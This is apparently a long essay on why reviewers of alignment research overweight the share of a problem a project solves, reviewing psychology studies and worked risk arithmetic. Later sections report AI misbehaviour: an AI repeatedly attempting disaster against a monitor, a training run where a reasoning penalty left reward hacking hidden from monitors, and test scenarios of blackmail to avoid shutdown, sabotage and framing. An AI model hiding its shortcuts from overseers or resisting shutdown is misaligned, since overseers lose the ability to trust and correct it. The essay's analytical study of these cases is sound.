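The method does not favour usefulness in every story. Sympathy accounted for the extra motivation when the researchers gave more detail about a single child, and responsibility accounted for it when they made the victim a closer relation. The last study in the 2015 paper used real money and showed each participant only one version of each story, and its results were largely the same. People also explain their choices in terms of usefulness. In Erlandsson, Björklund and Bäckström (2017), *Choice-justifications after allocating resources in helping dilemmas*, Swedish students chose between charity projects and rated their reasons.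 According to the 2023 review, impact was the only kind of reason that students who chose the higher share weighted more heavily than those who chose against it.

This is good evidence about what people think they are doing, but it doesn't show where the belief comes from. Participants rated their agreement with statements such as "I think one can do a lot of good" just before rating their motivation, and the two ratings may express nearly the same judgement. Sympathy may also matter in some cases. The review cites an experiment by Dickert and Slovic in which people felt less sympathy for a child who was one of many in need than for a child who appeared alone.

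If solving a high share of a problem makes a project seem more useful, telling reviewers to care more about impact will not help. They may already be trying to maximize impact and misjudging it. Scoring impact separately on the review form could even give the share more influence, because the misjudgement would appear in that score.

### Seeing one group instead of many individuals

Bartels and Burnett propose that people can picture fifty sea otters as fifty separate animals, as a single group, or as something in between. The more people picture a single group, the more they care about what fraction of it survives, because saving most of a group is more satisfying than saving a small part of one.

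Bartels and Burnett tested this with animations that changed how the victims moved but not how many there were. In one condition, each figure entered the screen from a different place and followed its own path, while in the other, the figures entered together in formation. Both groups of participants then saw the same rows of figures and the same numbers, such as 14 saved out of 17 versus 15 saved out of 175. In a separate check, 115 people rated the figures from −3 (distinct individuals) to 3 (a tight group). Figures that moved together averaged 1.84 and figures that moved independently averaged 0.86, so people saw even the independent figures as closer to a group than to distinct individuals.

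Thirty undergraduates then judged five pairs of programmes on a scale from 0, a strong preference for saving the greater number, to 1, a strong preference for saving the higher share. The average was 0.34 for students who had seen independent movement and 0.56 for those who had seen joint movement. In the anthrax story, the averages were 0.35 and 0.61. The difference for sea otters was in the same direction but small enough to be due to chance.

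In a second experiment, 50 undergraduates judged whether each choice was morally obligatory or forbidden. On a combined scale from −100 (saving more is obligatory) to 100 (saving the higher share is obligatory), their answers averaged −13 when the figures moved independently and 9 when they moved together. The difference came mostly from students who said the topic was close to their core moral convictions. Caring strongly about the issue did not consistently reduce the weight students gave to the share. Compared with the others, those with strong convictions leaned more towards the larger number when the figures moved independently, but more towards the higher share when the figures moved together.

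Since the numbers were identical in both conditions, neither a fixed curve nor the ease of reading a percentage can explain these differences. The samples were small, though, and the size of the effect is uncertain. Bartels and Burnett also suggest that people count individuals more readily for humans than for animals or natural resources, but they found no such difference in their experiments.

Reviewers of alignment research have no individual victims to picture, and they can easily see a named failure, such as exploration hacking, as one thing that a project either mostly fixes or barely touches. If group construal matters here, the share solved should matter more to them when a proposal describes one named failure than when it lists the separate incidents it would prevent.

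### Failing to correct the first answer

Some people may choose the higher share because they like proportions in general, and others because it is the first answer that comes to mind. To tell these explanations apart, Mata used a game in which comparing proportions gives the right answer. A player wins by drawing a red ball from either a small tray with 1 red ball in 10 or a large tray with 9 in 100. The small tray has better odds, but many people pick the large one because it holds more red balls. This mistake, called denominator neglect, is the reverse of proportion dominance, and people who generally think in proportions should avoid it.

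One hundred psychology students played 255 rounds with varying odds and made three rescue choices, including the one about the burning houses. The choices tested the weak form in some students and the strong form in the rest. Students picked the higher share 62% of the time when doing so saved just as many lives, but only 35% of the time when it saved one fewer. In the strong form, students who picked the higher share more often also neglected denominators more often (a correlation of 0.41) and decided faster (−0.39). Neither correlation was significant among students tested on the weak form.

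Mata used the same game to estimate how much control each student exercised. In some rounds the tray with more red balls also had the better odds, so both a hasty and a careful player would take it. In others it had the worse odds, and only a hasty player would. Two quantities follow:

*C* = (rate of taking the larger count when it is right) − (rate of taking it when it is wrong)

*A* = (rate of taking the larger count when it is wrong) ÷ (1 − *C*)

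*C* is an estimate of deliberate control, and *A* is an estimate of the pull of the larger count when control fails. A player who takes the tray with more red balls in 90% of the rounds where that is right, and in 30% of the rounds where it is wrong, has a *C* of 0.6 and an *A* of 0.75. The more often students gave up lives for the higher share, the lower their *C* tended to be (a correlation of −0.49), but there was no detectable relationship with *A*. Students who made that choice more often seem to have felt the same pull as the others but corrected it less often.

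In Mata's second study, 104 online participants made ten choices. They chose the option that saved the higher share 92% of the time when it also saved more lives or resources, and 52% of the time when it saved fewer. Participants who chose it more often when it saved fewer tended to decide faster (correlation with decision time −0.31). They also tended to score somewhat lower on a numeracy test (−0.20) and on the Cognitive Reflection Test (−0.26), which uses puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. These correlations are weak, and the last corresponds to about 7% of the variation between people. They are consistent with the link Bartels found between analytical thinking and a weaker preference for the higher share.

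People may learn at school to try proportions first. Mata quotes a puzzle about two runners, Ellen and Kim, who run equally fast, although Ellen started later. When Ellen has run 4 laps, Kim has run 12. How many has Kim run when Ellen has run 24? The proportional answer is 72, but Kim is always eight laps ahead, so the right answer is 32. Gillard and colleagues found that time pressure or a second task made people more likely to misuse proportions in problems like this, but had little effect on problems where proportions are appropriate.

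Other research has produced mixed results. Stanovich and West found no link between proportion dominance and scores on the SAT, the American college admission test. Kleber and colleagues found that people with better numerical skills gave *more* weight to proportions. Mata attributes the disagreement to whether choosing the higher share means giving something up, which differs between studies. This probably explains part of the disagreement, but it can't explain all of it, because Peters and colleagues found no link with numeracy in a design where, by Mata's own classification, choosing the higher share did mean saving fewer lives.

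### Using proportions when they suit

Mata and Vaz (2026), in *One life of ours equals X lives of theirs*, studied the closely related question of whether people judge a death to be a greater loss in a smaller population. In their first study, 200 people compared ten deaths in a small village with ten in a larger one. About 70% leaned towards seeing the deaths in the small village as the greater tragedy, and the leaning was slightly stronger when the larger village was eight times the size of the small one rather than four times.

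People applied proportional reasoning unevenly when their own country was involved. Mata and Vaz told American undergraduates that one country had four times the population of another, and asked how many deaths in the larger country would be as tragic as one death in the smaller. They counted any answer above one as proportional thinking. The share of students who gave such an answer was 53.5% when the United States was the smaller country, 41.5% when it was neither country, and 29.5% when it was the larger.

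These figures could also arise if students simply valued American lives more highly, without considering population at all. Mata and Vaz suggest comparing judgements with and without information about group size, which would help to separate the two explanations.

Study 3 used invented countries instead of real ones. The 183 participants included in the analysis read about a war between a small country and one four times as large, or about a war in which a third country had attacked both. They agreed more with proportional statements when the large country was the aggressor (0.22 versus −0.22 on a standardized scale). They also agreed more when the statements compared 1,000 deaths with 4,000 than when they compared one death with four (0.08 versus −0.08). The second result fits Bartels and Burnett's idea that people think more proportionally about groups than about individuals, and it comes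 from a larger sample and a different method.

A reviewer with a preferred research programme could favour it by citing the share solved when the programme addresses a small problem, and the size of the problem when it addresses a large one. One could detect this by checking whether reviewers change measures depending on whose project they are judging. A group of reviewers could do this without favouring high shares overall.

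### Which explanations can hold together

Most of these explanations concern different steps in a judgement, so several can be true at once. A person first pictures the victims as a group. The percentage is then easier to judge than the count, and diminishing sensitivity may widen the gap between them. The person concludes that the option with the higher share does more good, and may then check this against the absolute numbers. Motivation could affect which group they picture and how carefully they check.

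Some of these explanations conflict. Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues describe numbing as ingrained in how people perceive and think, but Bartels and Burnett changed how much weight people gave the share by changing an animation, and Olivola traces the curve to the events people remember. The exponent for deaths per day is also hard to reconcile with a fixed law of perception. People's response to size therefore seems more likely to be flexible than fixed.

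Researchers also disagree about how much of the preference is a mistake. Mata treats its strong form as a failure to think carefully. Baron had earlier suggested, similarly, that people confuse relative and absolute quantities. Bartels and Burnett object that confusion should disappear when the two numbers plainly conflict, yet people who reflect on the conflict still give the share some weight. Both sides may be right about different people. An experiment that gave participants ample time, all the figures and a reason to get the answer right would measure how much of the preference remains without haste or confusion.

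### When the effect should be strongest

If these explanations apply to research, the share solved should have most influence on reviewers when:

- they see one proposal at a time, with a percentage but no absolute figure that they know how to judge;
- the proposal draws a clear boundary around a single named problem;
- the proposal describes how much of that problem would remain, instead of how much total risk the project would remove;
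- they decide quickly, or would have to do arithmetic to compare the options;
- the higher share belongs to a project they already favour.

The first condition has the strongest evidence, because Erlandsson's experiments directly varied how people judged and used large samples. The condition about a clear boundary rests mainly on animations shown to 80 students, and the one about speed mostly on correlations. The last condition relies on a large extrapolation from findings about countries to research programmes.

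The first two conditions may often occur together in alignment review, because a proposal can state what percentage of a named failure it would remove even when there is no agreed figure for the failure's size. Giving reviewers more time would probably not be enough. Mata's participants could correct their first answer because they could see both counts, but a reviewer without even a rough estimate of the problem's size has no absolute number to check the percentage against.

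## When the share solved is a good reason to choose a problem

A high share solved is a good reason to choose a project if it means the project will do more good in absolute terms. This can happen because solving the last part of a problem provides most of the value, because several risks combine so that their probabilities multiply, because a high share shows that a method works, or because finishing one project helps later ones. A reviewer can include any of these effects when estimating a project's absolute contribution. If the reviewer then estimates that another project would do more good but still prefers this one for its percentage, the preference is an example of proportion dominance.

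Bartels can call the preference an error because his stories leave out all four reasons. His two programmes deal with identical problems in two populations, only one can go ahead, and there are no other options. Nothing learned in City A would help in City B. Research proposals seldom have such clear limits, so a reviewer has to find out whether one of the reasons applies.

A quick first check is to describe the project again with a different reference group, as Jenni and Loewenstein did with the Pittsburgh intersection. If a reviewer's preference changes when only the wording changes, that preference does not rest on a fact about the project. A good reason to care about the share solved holds under any description, as it does for a fence, where a single gap lets animals through.

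### When the last part carries most of the value

Some problems have a threshold: progress brings little benefit until it passes a certain point, and then most of the benefit arrives at once. Locking the second of two open doors is a simple example. A less obvious one arises when an AI system can attempt the same forbidden action many times. Suppose that a monitor catches each attempt with the same probability, that the attempts are independent, and that one success is enough to cause a disaster. The chance of stopping all *n* attempts is then the catch rate raised to the power *n*. For 100 attempts it works out as follows:

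| Attempts caught | Chance of stopping all 100 |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0.003% |
| 99% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 90% |
| 99.999% | 99.9% |

If an AI system makes a hundred attempts to cause a disaster and one success is enough, raising the catch rate from zero to 90% stops about 90 of them but leaves almost no chance of stopping them all. Raising it from 99% to 99.999% stops only about one more, yet it raises the chance of avoiding disaster from 37% to 99.9%. If the system could make only one attempt, the same improvement would raise that chance by about one percentage point.

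People can argue either way about Milwaukee's spending on its water supply. In 1993 the parasite *Cryptosporidium* got through the city's treatment plants. More than 400,000 people, about half of those the city supplied, reported symptoms, according to Scientific American's *U.S. Drinking-Water Systems Still Haven’t Defeated This Nasty Parasite*. More than 4,000 went to hospital and at least 100 died. The city's $89 million upgrade raised the share of the parasite removed from about 99% to 99.999%. Bartels thinks the upgrade's appeal was the chance of solving the problem completely, since the absolute improvement was quite small.

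The improvement is small relative to the number of parasites in the incoming water. If illness rises in proportion to the number of parasites people swallow, the old filters already prevented 99% of the harm. But residents swallow only the parasites that get through, and the new filters let through a thousandth as many.

How much this matters depends on how many parasites it takes to make somebody ill. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each resident would swallow 10,000 parasites from untreated water and that 100 are enough to cause illness. Removing 99% leaves each resident with 100, so everybody still falls ill. Removing 99.999% leaves one parasite for every ten residents, and nobody falls ill.

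The outbreak lends some support to the threshold reading, because so many people fell ill from water that had passed through the plants. Concentrating on filters also made sense. As the CDC, the American public health agency, points out, the parasite is highly resistant to the chemical disinfectants used on drinking water, so treatment plants have to remove it physically.

The case against the spending starts from the cause of the outbreak, which was ineffective filtration at one of the city's two plants. The 99% figure is a later estimate and may not describe that plant's performance at the time. If properly working filters already kept people healthy, the value of the upgrade depends on how likely another breakdown was and whether the new equipment would have prevented it. An upgrade certain to prevent one repeat of 1993 would cost about $890,000 per death avoided, not counting illness.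 If the chance of a repeat was only 1 in 100, that cost would rise to $89 million.

The money also paid for more than one improvement. Milwaukee Water Works' *Water Quality Assurances in Milwaukee* credits a series of barriers, including protection of the source water and ozone disinfection, with having "all but eliminated" the risk of illness. To judge whether the city spent its money well, we would need an estimate of how many people the remaining 1% of parasites would have made ill, not just the removal rate.

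A threshold justifies choosing a project only if the project will get past it and no other gap would let the same harm through. This reasoning does not support the hypothetical Project A, which removes 80% of a small failure. If that failure has a threshold, the remaining 20% may be enough to do all the damage, in which case A is worth less than the additive formula suggests. A team's appeal to a threshold is probably an excuse if the team cannot say roughly where the threshold lies, or has defined its subproblem in a way that excludes the nearest open gap.

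### When risks multiply

If humanity has to avoid every one of several independent catastrophes, its chance of survival is the product of its chances of avoiding each one. Suppose that one catastrophe has a probability of 40% and another a probability of 2%:

chance of survival = (1 − 0.40) × (1 − 0.02) = 58.8%

Project B cuts the first risk by 5%, from 40% to 38%, which raises the chance of survival to 60.8%. Project A cuts the second risk by 80%, from 2% to 0.4%, which raises the chance of survival to only 59.8%. B is now worth about twice as much as A, up from a quarter more under simple addition.

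Preventing one catastrophe helps only if the other does not happen anyway. A's reduction of 1.6 percentage points helps only in the 60% of cases where humanity avoids the large catastrophe, so it adds 0.96 points to the chance of survival. B's reduction of 2 points helps in the 98% of cases where humanity avoids the other catastrophe, so it adds 1.96 points.

The ranking changes as the large risk shrinks:

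| Large risk | Survival with neither project | After cutting the large risk by 5% | After cutting the 2% risk by 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 58.8% | 60.8% | 59.8% |
| 30% | 68.6% | 70.1% | 69.7% |
| 20% | 78.4% | 79.4% | 79.7% |
| 10% | 88.2% | 88.7% | 89.6% |

The two projects are equally good when the large risk is about 24.6%. Below that, the project that solves the higher share is better, mainly because 5% of a smaller risk is a smaller amount. If the first project always removed two percentage points, it would stay ahead whatever the size of the large risk. Someone who added instead of multiplying would put the break-even point at 32%, and would therefore wrongly choose the small problem when the large risk is between 24.6% and 32%.

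The proportion that matters in this calculation is the one by which a project raises the chance of survival. *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks* (Elga, Zhu and Griffiths, 2025) gives an example with two catastrophes that humanity would survive with probabilities of 4% and 40%. Raising the first chance to 9% multiplies it by 2.25, while raising the second to 80% only doubles it. The first improvement is therefore better, since it makes the chance of surviving both catastrophes 3.6% (9% × 40%) rather than 3.2% (4% × 80%). Someone who compared the shares of each risk removed, about 5% and two thirds, would choose the wrong improvement, as would someone who compared the percentage points removed.

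Elga and colleagues derive a general rule for dividing a budget among risks. Each risk gets a ratio, which is the current chance of surviving it divided by its addressability, or how much that chance would rise if the whole budget went there. The money goes first to the risk with the lowest ratio. If each invented project would use up the budget, the ratio is 0.60 ÷ 0.02 = 30 for the large risk and 0.98 ÷ 0.016 = 61 for the small one, so the large risk comes first. The rule assumes that the risks are independent and that each extra dollar buys the same improvement, which Elga and colleagues admit is unrealistic in most cases.

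People find this kind of problem hard. Elga and colleagues asked 2,072 online participants to divide an imaginary $100 million among three existential risks. On average, they spread the money too evenly and gave too little to the risks that humanity was least likely to survive. They took much better account of how far the money would reduce each risk. Some participants were also shown how many times higher the full budget would make each chance of survival, but they did no better. Elga and colleagues suggest showing people complete spending plans, each labelled with the total risk it would remove, though they did not test this.

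In *The Worst-First Heuristic*, Lewis, Feiler and Adner (2023) found an apparently contrary result, that people favour the weakest link too much. In nine experiments with 3,653 participants, success required two events, and people invested more in the less likely one even when improving the likelier one would have helped at least as much. The two results come from different tasks, and it is unclear which would apply to a grants panel. Neither tests proportion dominance, but both are reasons to calculate the product of the probabilities instead of estimating it intuitively.

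The multiplication hardly matters when the risks are small. If every risk is below 10%, it changes the comparison between two projects by about 11% at most, far less than the uncertainty in most estimates of AI risk. A reviewer can then add up the percentage points instead.

#### Layers of defence

The share solved is exactly the right measure in a different situation, where a single catastrophe has to break through several defences. Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020), in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, describe three such layers. People may prevent a catastrophe from starting, respond before it becomes global, or survive it and recover. The probability of extinction from that catastrophe is

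*p* = *c* × *g* × *e*

where *c* is the chance that the catastrophe starts, *g* the chance that it then becomes global, and *e* the chance that it then kills everyone. With invented values of 50%, 20% and 10%, *p* is 1%. Halving any of the three halves *p*, whichever layer it is. Removing the same five percentage points from different layers has very different effects: taking them off *c* lowers *p* to 0.9%, while taking them off *e* lowers it to 0.5%.

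Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore advise asking how many times the available money could halve each probability. A layer that almost always fails may be the wrong place to start. For example, a large asteroid that has struck will very probably do global damage, and there may be little anyone can do to change this. The money would then do more good if spent on deflecting asteroids or securing food supplies.

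This rule applies within a single catastrophe. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues leave open how to divide money between different catastrophes, and the size of each risk matters again in that decision. Halving a 1% risk of extinction removes half a percentage point of risk, 100 times as much as halving a 0.01% risk.

The rule also assumes that strengthening one layer leaves the others as effective as before. Dung and Mai (2025) show why this matters in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*. If ten safety techniques each fail 10% of the time, independently of one another, all ten will fail only once in ten billion cases. If they always fail in the same conditions, the chance that all ten fail is 10%, the same as for one technique alone. Dung and Mai compared seven alignment techniques against seven possible causes of failure and tentatively concluded that the techniques share many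 of these causes. They argue that funders should often prefer a technique that fails in different conditions from the others over a more reliable one that fails when the others do.

An intelligent opponent makes independence harder to achieve. OscarD (2025) points out in *When is defense in depth unhelpful?* that such an opponent can probe every layer and target its weakest point, so a capable enough attacker might get past many weak defences with little extra effort. One very secure layer could then be worth more than several weak ones.

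A team should first establish whether one failure is enough for disaster or whether several defences have to fail together. If one is enough, solving a high share of a small risk has no special value. If several have to fail, cutting one layer's failure rate by 80% cuts the risk of that catastrophe by 80%, provided the other layers work as well as before on the attacks that still get through. A team that appeals to defence in depth should be able to name the other layers and describe an attack that they would miss and its own layer would stop. If it can't, the fact that failure rates multiply across layers is no reason to favour its project.

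### When a high share shows that a method works

A project may solve a high share of its problem because its method is good. The usual way to take this into account is the importance, tractability and neglectedness framework, which funders and career advisers use to compare problems. The funder Coefficient Giving created it. A quantitative version appears in 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, published by an organisation that advises people on careers with a large social impact. It calls importance "scale" and tractability "solvability", and multiplies three factors:

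- importance = good done ÷ share of the problem solved
- tractability = share of the problem solved ÷ proportional increase in resources
- neglectedness = proportional increase in resources ÷ extra dollars

The intermediate terms cancel, leaving the good done per extra dollar. 80,000 Hours measures tractability by asking what fraction of the remaining problem doubling the direct effort would solve. An earlier version scored tractability qualitatively, according to *Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world's problems*. In its examples of the new measure, doubling the resources might reduce the damage by 10% to 100% where progress is easy, but might solve only another 1% where it is slow.

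The share solved is a legitimate consideration, but it has to be multiplied by the size of the problem. If two problems are equally neglected and one is a hundred times smaller, the smaller one is the better choice if doubling the effort would solve a share of it more than a hundred times as large. A small share can also count against a large problem. Ageing contributes to almost two thirds of the world's ill health and few institutes work on its causes, but many scientists believe it is very hard to solve, which 80,000 Hours considers a major reason not to work on it now. A reviewer who passes over a huge problem because nobody can make progress on it is not showing proportion dominance.

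The 80,000 Hours framework scores a 10% chance of solving an entire problem the same as a guaranteed 10% reduction in the problem. An ambitious project that will probably fail can therefore still have a respectable expected share of the problem solved, and a reviewer who compares only the most likely results will undervalue it.

The framework can still mislead if its users change the definition of the problem halfway through. Imagine a problem that accounts for 40 points of risk, receives $10 million a year and consists of ten equal parts. Doubling the effort would solve 10% of the whole or 10% of any one part, and smaller increases would solve proportionally less. A funder has an extra $1 million:

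| How the funder defines the problem | Importance | Share solved by doubling | Increase in resources | Estimated benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The whole problem throughout | 40 points | 10% | 10% | 0.4 points |
| One part throughout | 4 points | 10% | 100% | 0.4 points |
| The whole for importance, one part for the rest | 40 points | 10% | 100% | 4 points |

The first two rows agree because a narrower definition lowers the importance by as much as it raises the neglectedness. The third row is wrong by a factor of ten because the funder justifies a project by the danger of misaligned AI in general but judges its progress against one small subproblem.

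Even with consistent definitions, carefully chosen narrow problems tend to score better than broad ones. 80,000 Hours gives the example of malaria, which looks more pressing than global health as a whole because it is an especially promising part of that field. That result is valid, but it would be unfair to compare the best part of one field with the average of another. A reviewer considering a narrow project on a small failure should compare it with the best narrow project on the large one.

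A high share can also be evidence of how well a method works, but only if the denominator counts cases in which somebody tried the method. In the anthrax story, 75% and 25% show how far a limited supply of antibiotic would go in two cities of different sizes, not that the drug works better in City A. If a safety technique stops 80 of the 100 attacks its developers tried against it, the percentage does measure how well the technique works on those attacks, though not how well it would work on stronger ones.

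Tractability justifies choosing a small problem if the higher share solved more than makes up for the smaller size, using the same definition of the problem throughout. It can also justify the choice if the method is likely to work on a larger problem, but then the team should name that problem and explain why the method would carry over. A quick trial on a harder case would be better still. A team may be using tractability as an excuse if it mentions tractability in its proposal and never returns to importance, or if it keeps calling its method promising for larger problems after the method has failed on them.

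### When finished work helps later work

The organisational theorist Karl Weick makes the general case for choosing problems that people can finish. In *Small Wins* (1984), he argues that defining social problems on a massive scale makes them harder to solve, because the problems then exceed what anyone can think through and leave people too agitated to work well. He recommends a series of small wins instead, each "a concrete, complete outcome of moderate importance".

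Weick accepts that one small win may seem unimportant by itself, but the benefits come from a series of them. Once people have put one solution in place, they can often see the next solvable problem more clearly. Allies join, opponents give up, and resources flow towards the winners, who can then attempt something slightly larger. Earlier wins also stay in place and can support later work.

Much of this could apply to research. A team that finishes a project finds out whether its idea was right, which a team that stops halfway may never learn. The finished project may also leave behind a dataset, a proof technique or software that others can use, and the team's junior members have seen a project through. These benefits do not depend on how much risk the problem accounted for, so a small problem can produce as many of them as a large one.

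Indirect benefits still belong in the estimate of absolute contribution. 80,000 Hours suggests counting information, movement building and benefits to other problems under importance. Project A starts 0.4 points behind Project B. Suppose A's methods might allow a later team to remove another 10% of the 40-point failure, which would be worth 4 points. Ignoring the cost of the later work, A makes up the difference if completing it raises the later team's chance of success by 10 percentage points more than completing B would. That is a substantial claim, but it is reasonable in some cases.

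People can learn from unfinished work too, so the comparison with B matters. A first attempt on a neglected problem may show that it is easier than people thought, which 80,000 Hours counts as a reason to explore new areas. B's team might remove only 5% of the large failure and still learn which approaches are hopeless. Learning is a reason to prefer the project with the higher share only when the knowledge comes from finishing, for example because a half-finished proof establishes nothing or a tool can't be tested until all its parts work.

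Weick's point about resources should be applied carefully for the same reason. The money and recruits that follow a visible success are useful if the field then takes on larger problems. If they go to more problems of the same size, the field will accumulate small wins without getting any closer to preventing the large failure, and its success at raising money will hide this. Weick wrote about social problems and did not claim that every sequence of small wins leads to a big one.

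A team that justifies a project by what it will teach them should therefore name the next project, who would do it, and which result from the current project it needs. They should also explain what they would do differently if the current project failed, because a result that could not change anyone's plans teaches them little. The team's past work is the best evidence of whether the lessons will be used. The argument deserves weight if other researchers have used the team's finished projects to attempt harder problems, but not if every project has only led to another of the same size, with the large problem always left for later.

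## How to find what a percentage in an alignment result is a percentage of

Alignment researchers often report results as shares: of test cases passed, of bad behaviour removed, or of a model's internal activity explained. A reviewer cannot turn such a share into an absolute contribution without knowing its denominator. Four steps help to find it:

1. **Name the denominator.** Write the result out as "X% of all the ...", including what the researchers counted and when. If nobody can finish the sentence, the figure is not ready to use.
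2. **Ask who chose it and why.** Researchers may pick a denominator because it is easy to count, because their field already uses it, or because it makes the test harder.
3. **Ask what lies outside it.** List the cases that the measure could not have picked up, and estimate how much of the whole problem they make up.
4. **Ask how the outside changed.** It may have improved along with the measured part, stayed the same or got worse.

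The last step matters because the effect on the whole problem is a weighted average:

overall reduction = *f* × reduction inside + (1 − *f*) × reduction outside

Here *f* is the fraction of the whole problem that the denominator covers. Suppose a benchmark covers a quarter of the harm from some failure, so *f* = 0.25, and a new training method removes 80% of that quarter. If the harm outside the benchmark doesn't change, the method removes 20% of the total harm. If the harm outside also falls by 80%, so does the total. But if the harm outside grows by more than about 27%, the total harm increases even though the benchmark score improves.

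### Google's training run

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it to catch misconduct. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to this written reasoning. The shortcuts were a form of reward hacking, or scoring well on a task without doing it properly. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%.

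Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), gives a 61% fall in the frequency of hacking-related terms since the start of training. The figure is therefore a percentage of how often those terms appeared at the start, not of how often the model took shortcuts. Counting words makes sense for a team that monitors models by reading their reasoning. In this run, however, the penalty acted on the same text, so training could lower the count by changing what the model wrote without changing what it did.

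The word count doesn't include shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them. These made up 11.2% of all its shortcuts at the start of training and 36.4% at the end. Google also found that features associated with reward hacking became 26% more common in the model's solutions.

These percentages have different denominators, so combining them can go badly wrong. The table starts from 100 shortcuts and compares two ways of reading the figures:

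| | Start of training | End, if openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61% | End, if all shortcuts rose by 26% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discussed openly | 88.8 | 34.6 | 80.1 |
| Not mentioned | 11.2 | 19.8 | 45.9 |
| Total | 100 | 54.4 | 126 |

The penalty looks like a partial success in the middle column, because the total falls by almost half. The right-hand column fits the evidence from the solutions better. It also fits the fall in hacking-related terms if the model still mentioned many of its shortcuts but used fewer of the words Google counted. Neither column is exact, since hack-like features are only an indirect sign of hacking. But unmentioned shortcuts increase in both columns, and the total would have had to fall by 69% to keep their number the same.

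The penalty probably caused the change in wording, because mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible to the training process. Both the accident and the analysis concern a small run that was not part of any production model, so the percentages are not rates for Gemini 4 Argon. Dragan and Popa use the case to explain why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

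### Variance explained by sparse autoencoders

As a language model processes text, each layer represents every word or word fragment as a long list of numbers, called activations. A *sparse autoencoder* is a separate network that rewrites each list as a combination of a few patterns from a large dictionary. Researchers hope that each pattern corresponds to something a person can recognise, such as legal terminology. They commonly judge the result by the variance it explains:

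variance explained = 1 − (average squared error ÷ average squared distance from the mean)

A score of 0% means the autoencoder does no better than always guessing the average activation, and 100% means it reproduces the activations perfectly.

In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) trained autoencoders on the open-weight model Qwen-2.5-7B. The autoencoders explained 99.96% of the variance. The denominator is the total variance in the activations, about 99.9% of which lies along a single direction because a few activations take enormous values. Earlier research found that these values can be mostly independent of the text the model is reading. The autoencoders left 33% of the variance outside that direction unexplained.

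The two results are consistent because the other directions make up only about 0.11% of the total, and a third of that is roughly 0.04%. An autoencoder that reproduced only the dominant direction would score about 99.89%. Almost everything a researcher would want to learn from the tool therefore affects only the last tenth of a percentage point of the score.

Training a sparse autoencoder means reducing its squared error, so variance explained is the natural score to report, even for researchers who aren't trying to flatter the method. But this score gives more weight to large activations, which are not necessarily the important ones. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) adds that it doesn't reflect how reconstruction errors affect the model's performance.

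The score can also hide progress. Delisle and Tan trained new autoencoders with the dominant direction removed, then added it back. For Qwen, this cut the error in the remaining directions by 33.9%, from 33% unexplained to about 22%, but the usual score would have risen only from 99.96% to 99.98%. The gains for the other models they tested were much smaller, between 0.8% and 4.9%.

How misleading the score is depends on the model and on which positions in each text the researchers include. Leaving out the first position cuts the dominant direction's share of the variance from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B, but in Qwen the share stays at 99.7%.

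Changing the denominator can give a very different impression of a result, even when no single direction dominates. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, built artificial activations from 3,200 known patterns so that they could check which ones an autoencoder found. In their more realistic test, four autoencoder designs each explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the patterns and the fourth recovered 43%. Almost all the recovered patterns were among the most frequent. That would be a serious gap for a safety researcher looking for something a model does rarely.

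Korznikov and colleagues also tested how well an autoencoder could score without learning much, by keeping parts of it at or near random values. On activations from real models, the best of these versions explained 79% of the variance, compared with 85% for a fully trained one. A reviewer can ask for a similar baseline whenever a percentage looks impressive, because a score of 85% means less if a partly random method reaches 79%.

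### Prompts that Anthropic could explain

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic reported a much lower percentage for the more ambitious goal of tracing the steps by which Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's models, arrives at an answer. They replaced part of the model with a more interpretable approximation, graphed the steps it used on a given prompt, and tested the graph by intervening in the original model. Asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model appeared to work out "Texas" on the way to "Austin". When the researchers replaced its representation of Texas with one of California, it answered "Sacramento".

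The method gave the researchers satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The denominator is the set of prompts they picked, not a random sample of what people ask Claude, and they judged for themselves which insights were satisfying. They describe their published examples as a biased sample. Even the successful analyses captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. If that fraction were, hypothetically, a tenth, the method would explain about 2.5% of the mechanisms at work across the prompts they tried.

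The unexplained part includes the failed prompts and the model's attention patterns, which the method takes as given. Lindsey and colleagues warn that their method could easily miss a computation that matters for safety, so failing to find a problem would be only weak evidence that a model is safe. To find out how the unexplained part changes as the method improves, researchers would need to run each new version on the same set of prompts.

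Researchers sometimes choose a denominator that makes their result look worse. The companion paper, *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), reports that in a smaller model, the approximation chose the same next word as the original 50% of the time. The team had excluded words that the original predicted with at least 80% confidence, because these were too easy to be interesting. Including them would probably have raised the percentage without improving the tool, so a reviewer who compared only percentages would penalise the team for setting a harder test.

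### A benchmark with a misalignment rate of zero

In 2025 Anthropic published tests in which an AI agent in a fictional situation could reach its goal by doing something seriously harmful, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Claude Opus 4.5 scores 0% on this agentic misalignment benchmark, where lower is better. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) point out in *Teaching Claude Why* that the tests cover specific scenarios: blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime. They write that the 0% describes performance on the current tests and does not guarantee safety in other situations.

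There are fewer separate situations than runs. According to a passage quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, Anthropic withheld the full results of an expanded version of the suite for another model, Claude Haiku 4.5. The model often said that it was being tested, and the whole suite consisted of many similar variants of three scenarios. A thousand runs on such a suite would measure behaviour in those scenarios more precisely but add little information about others.

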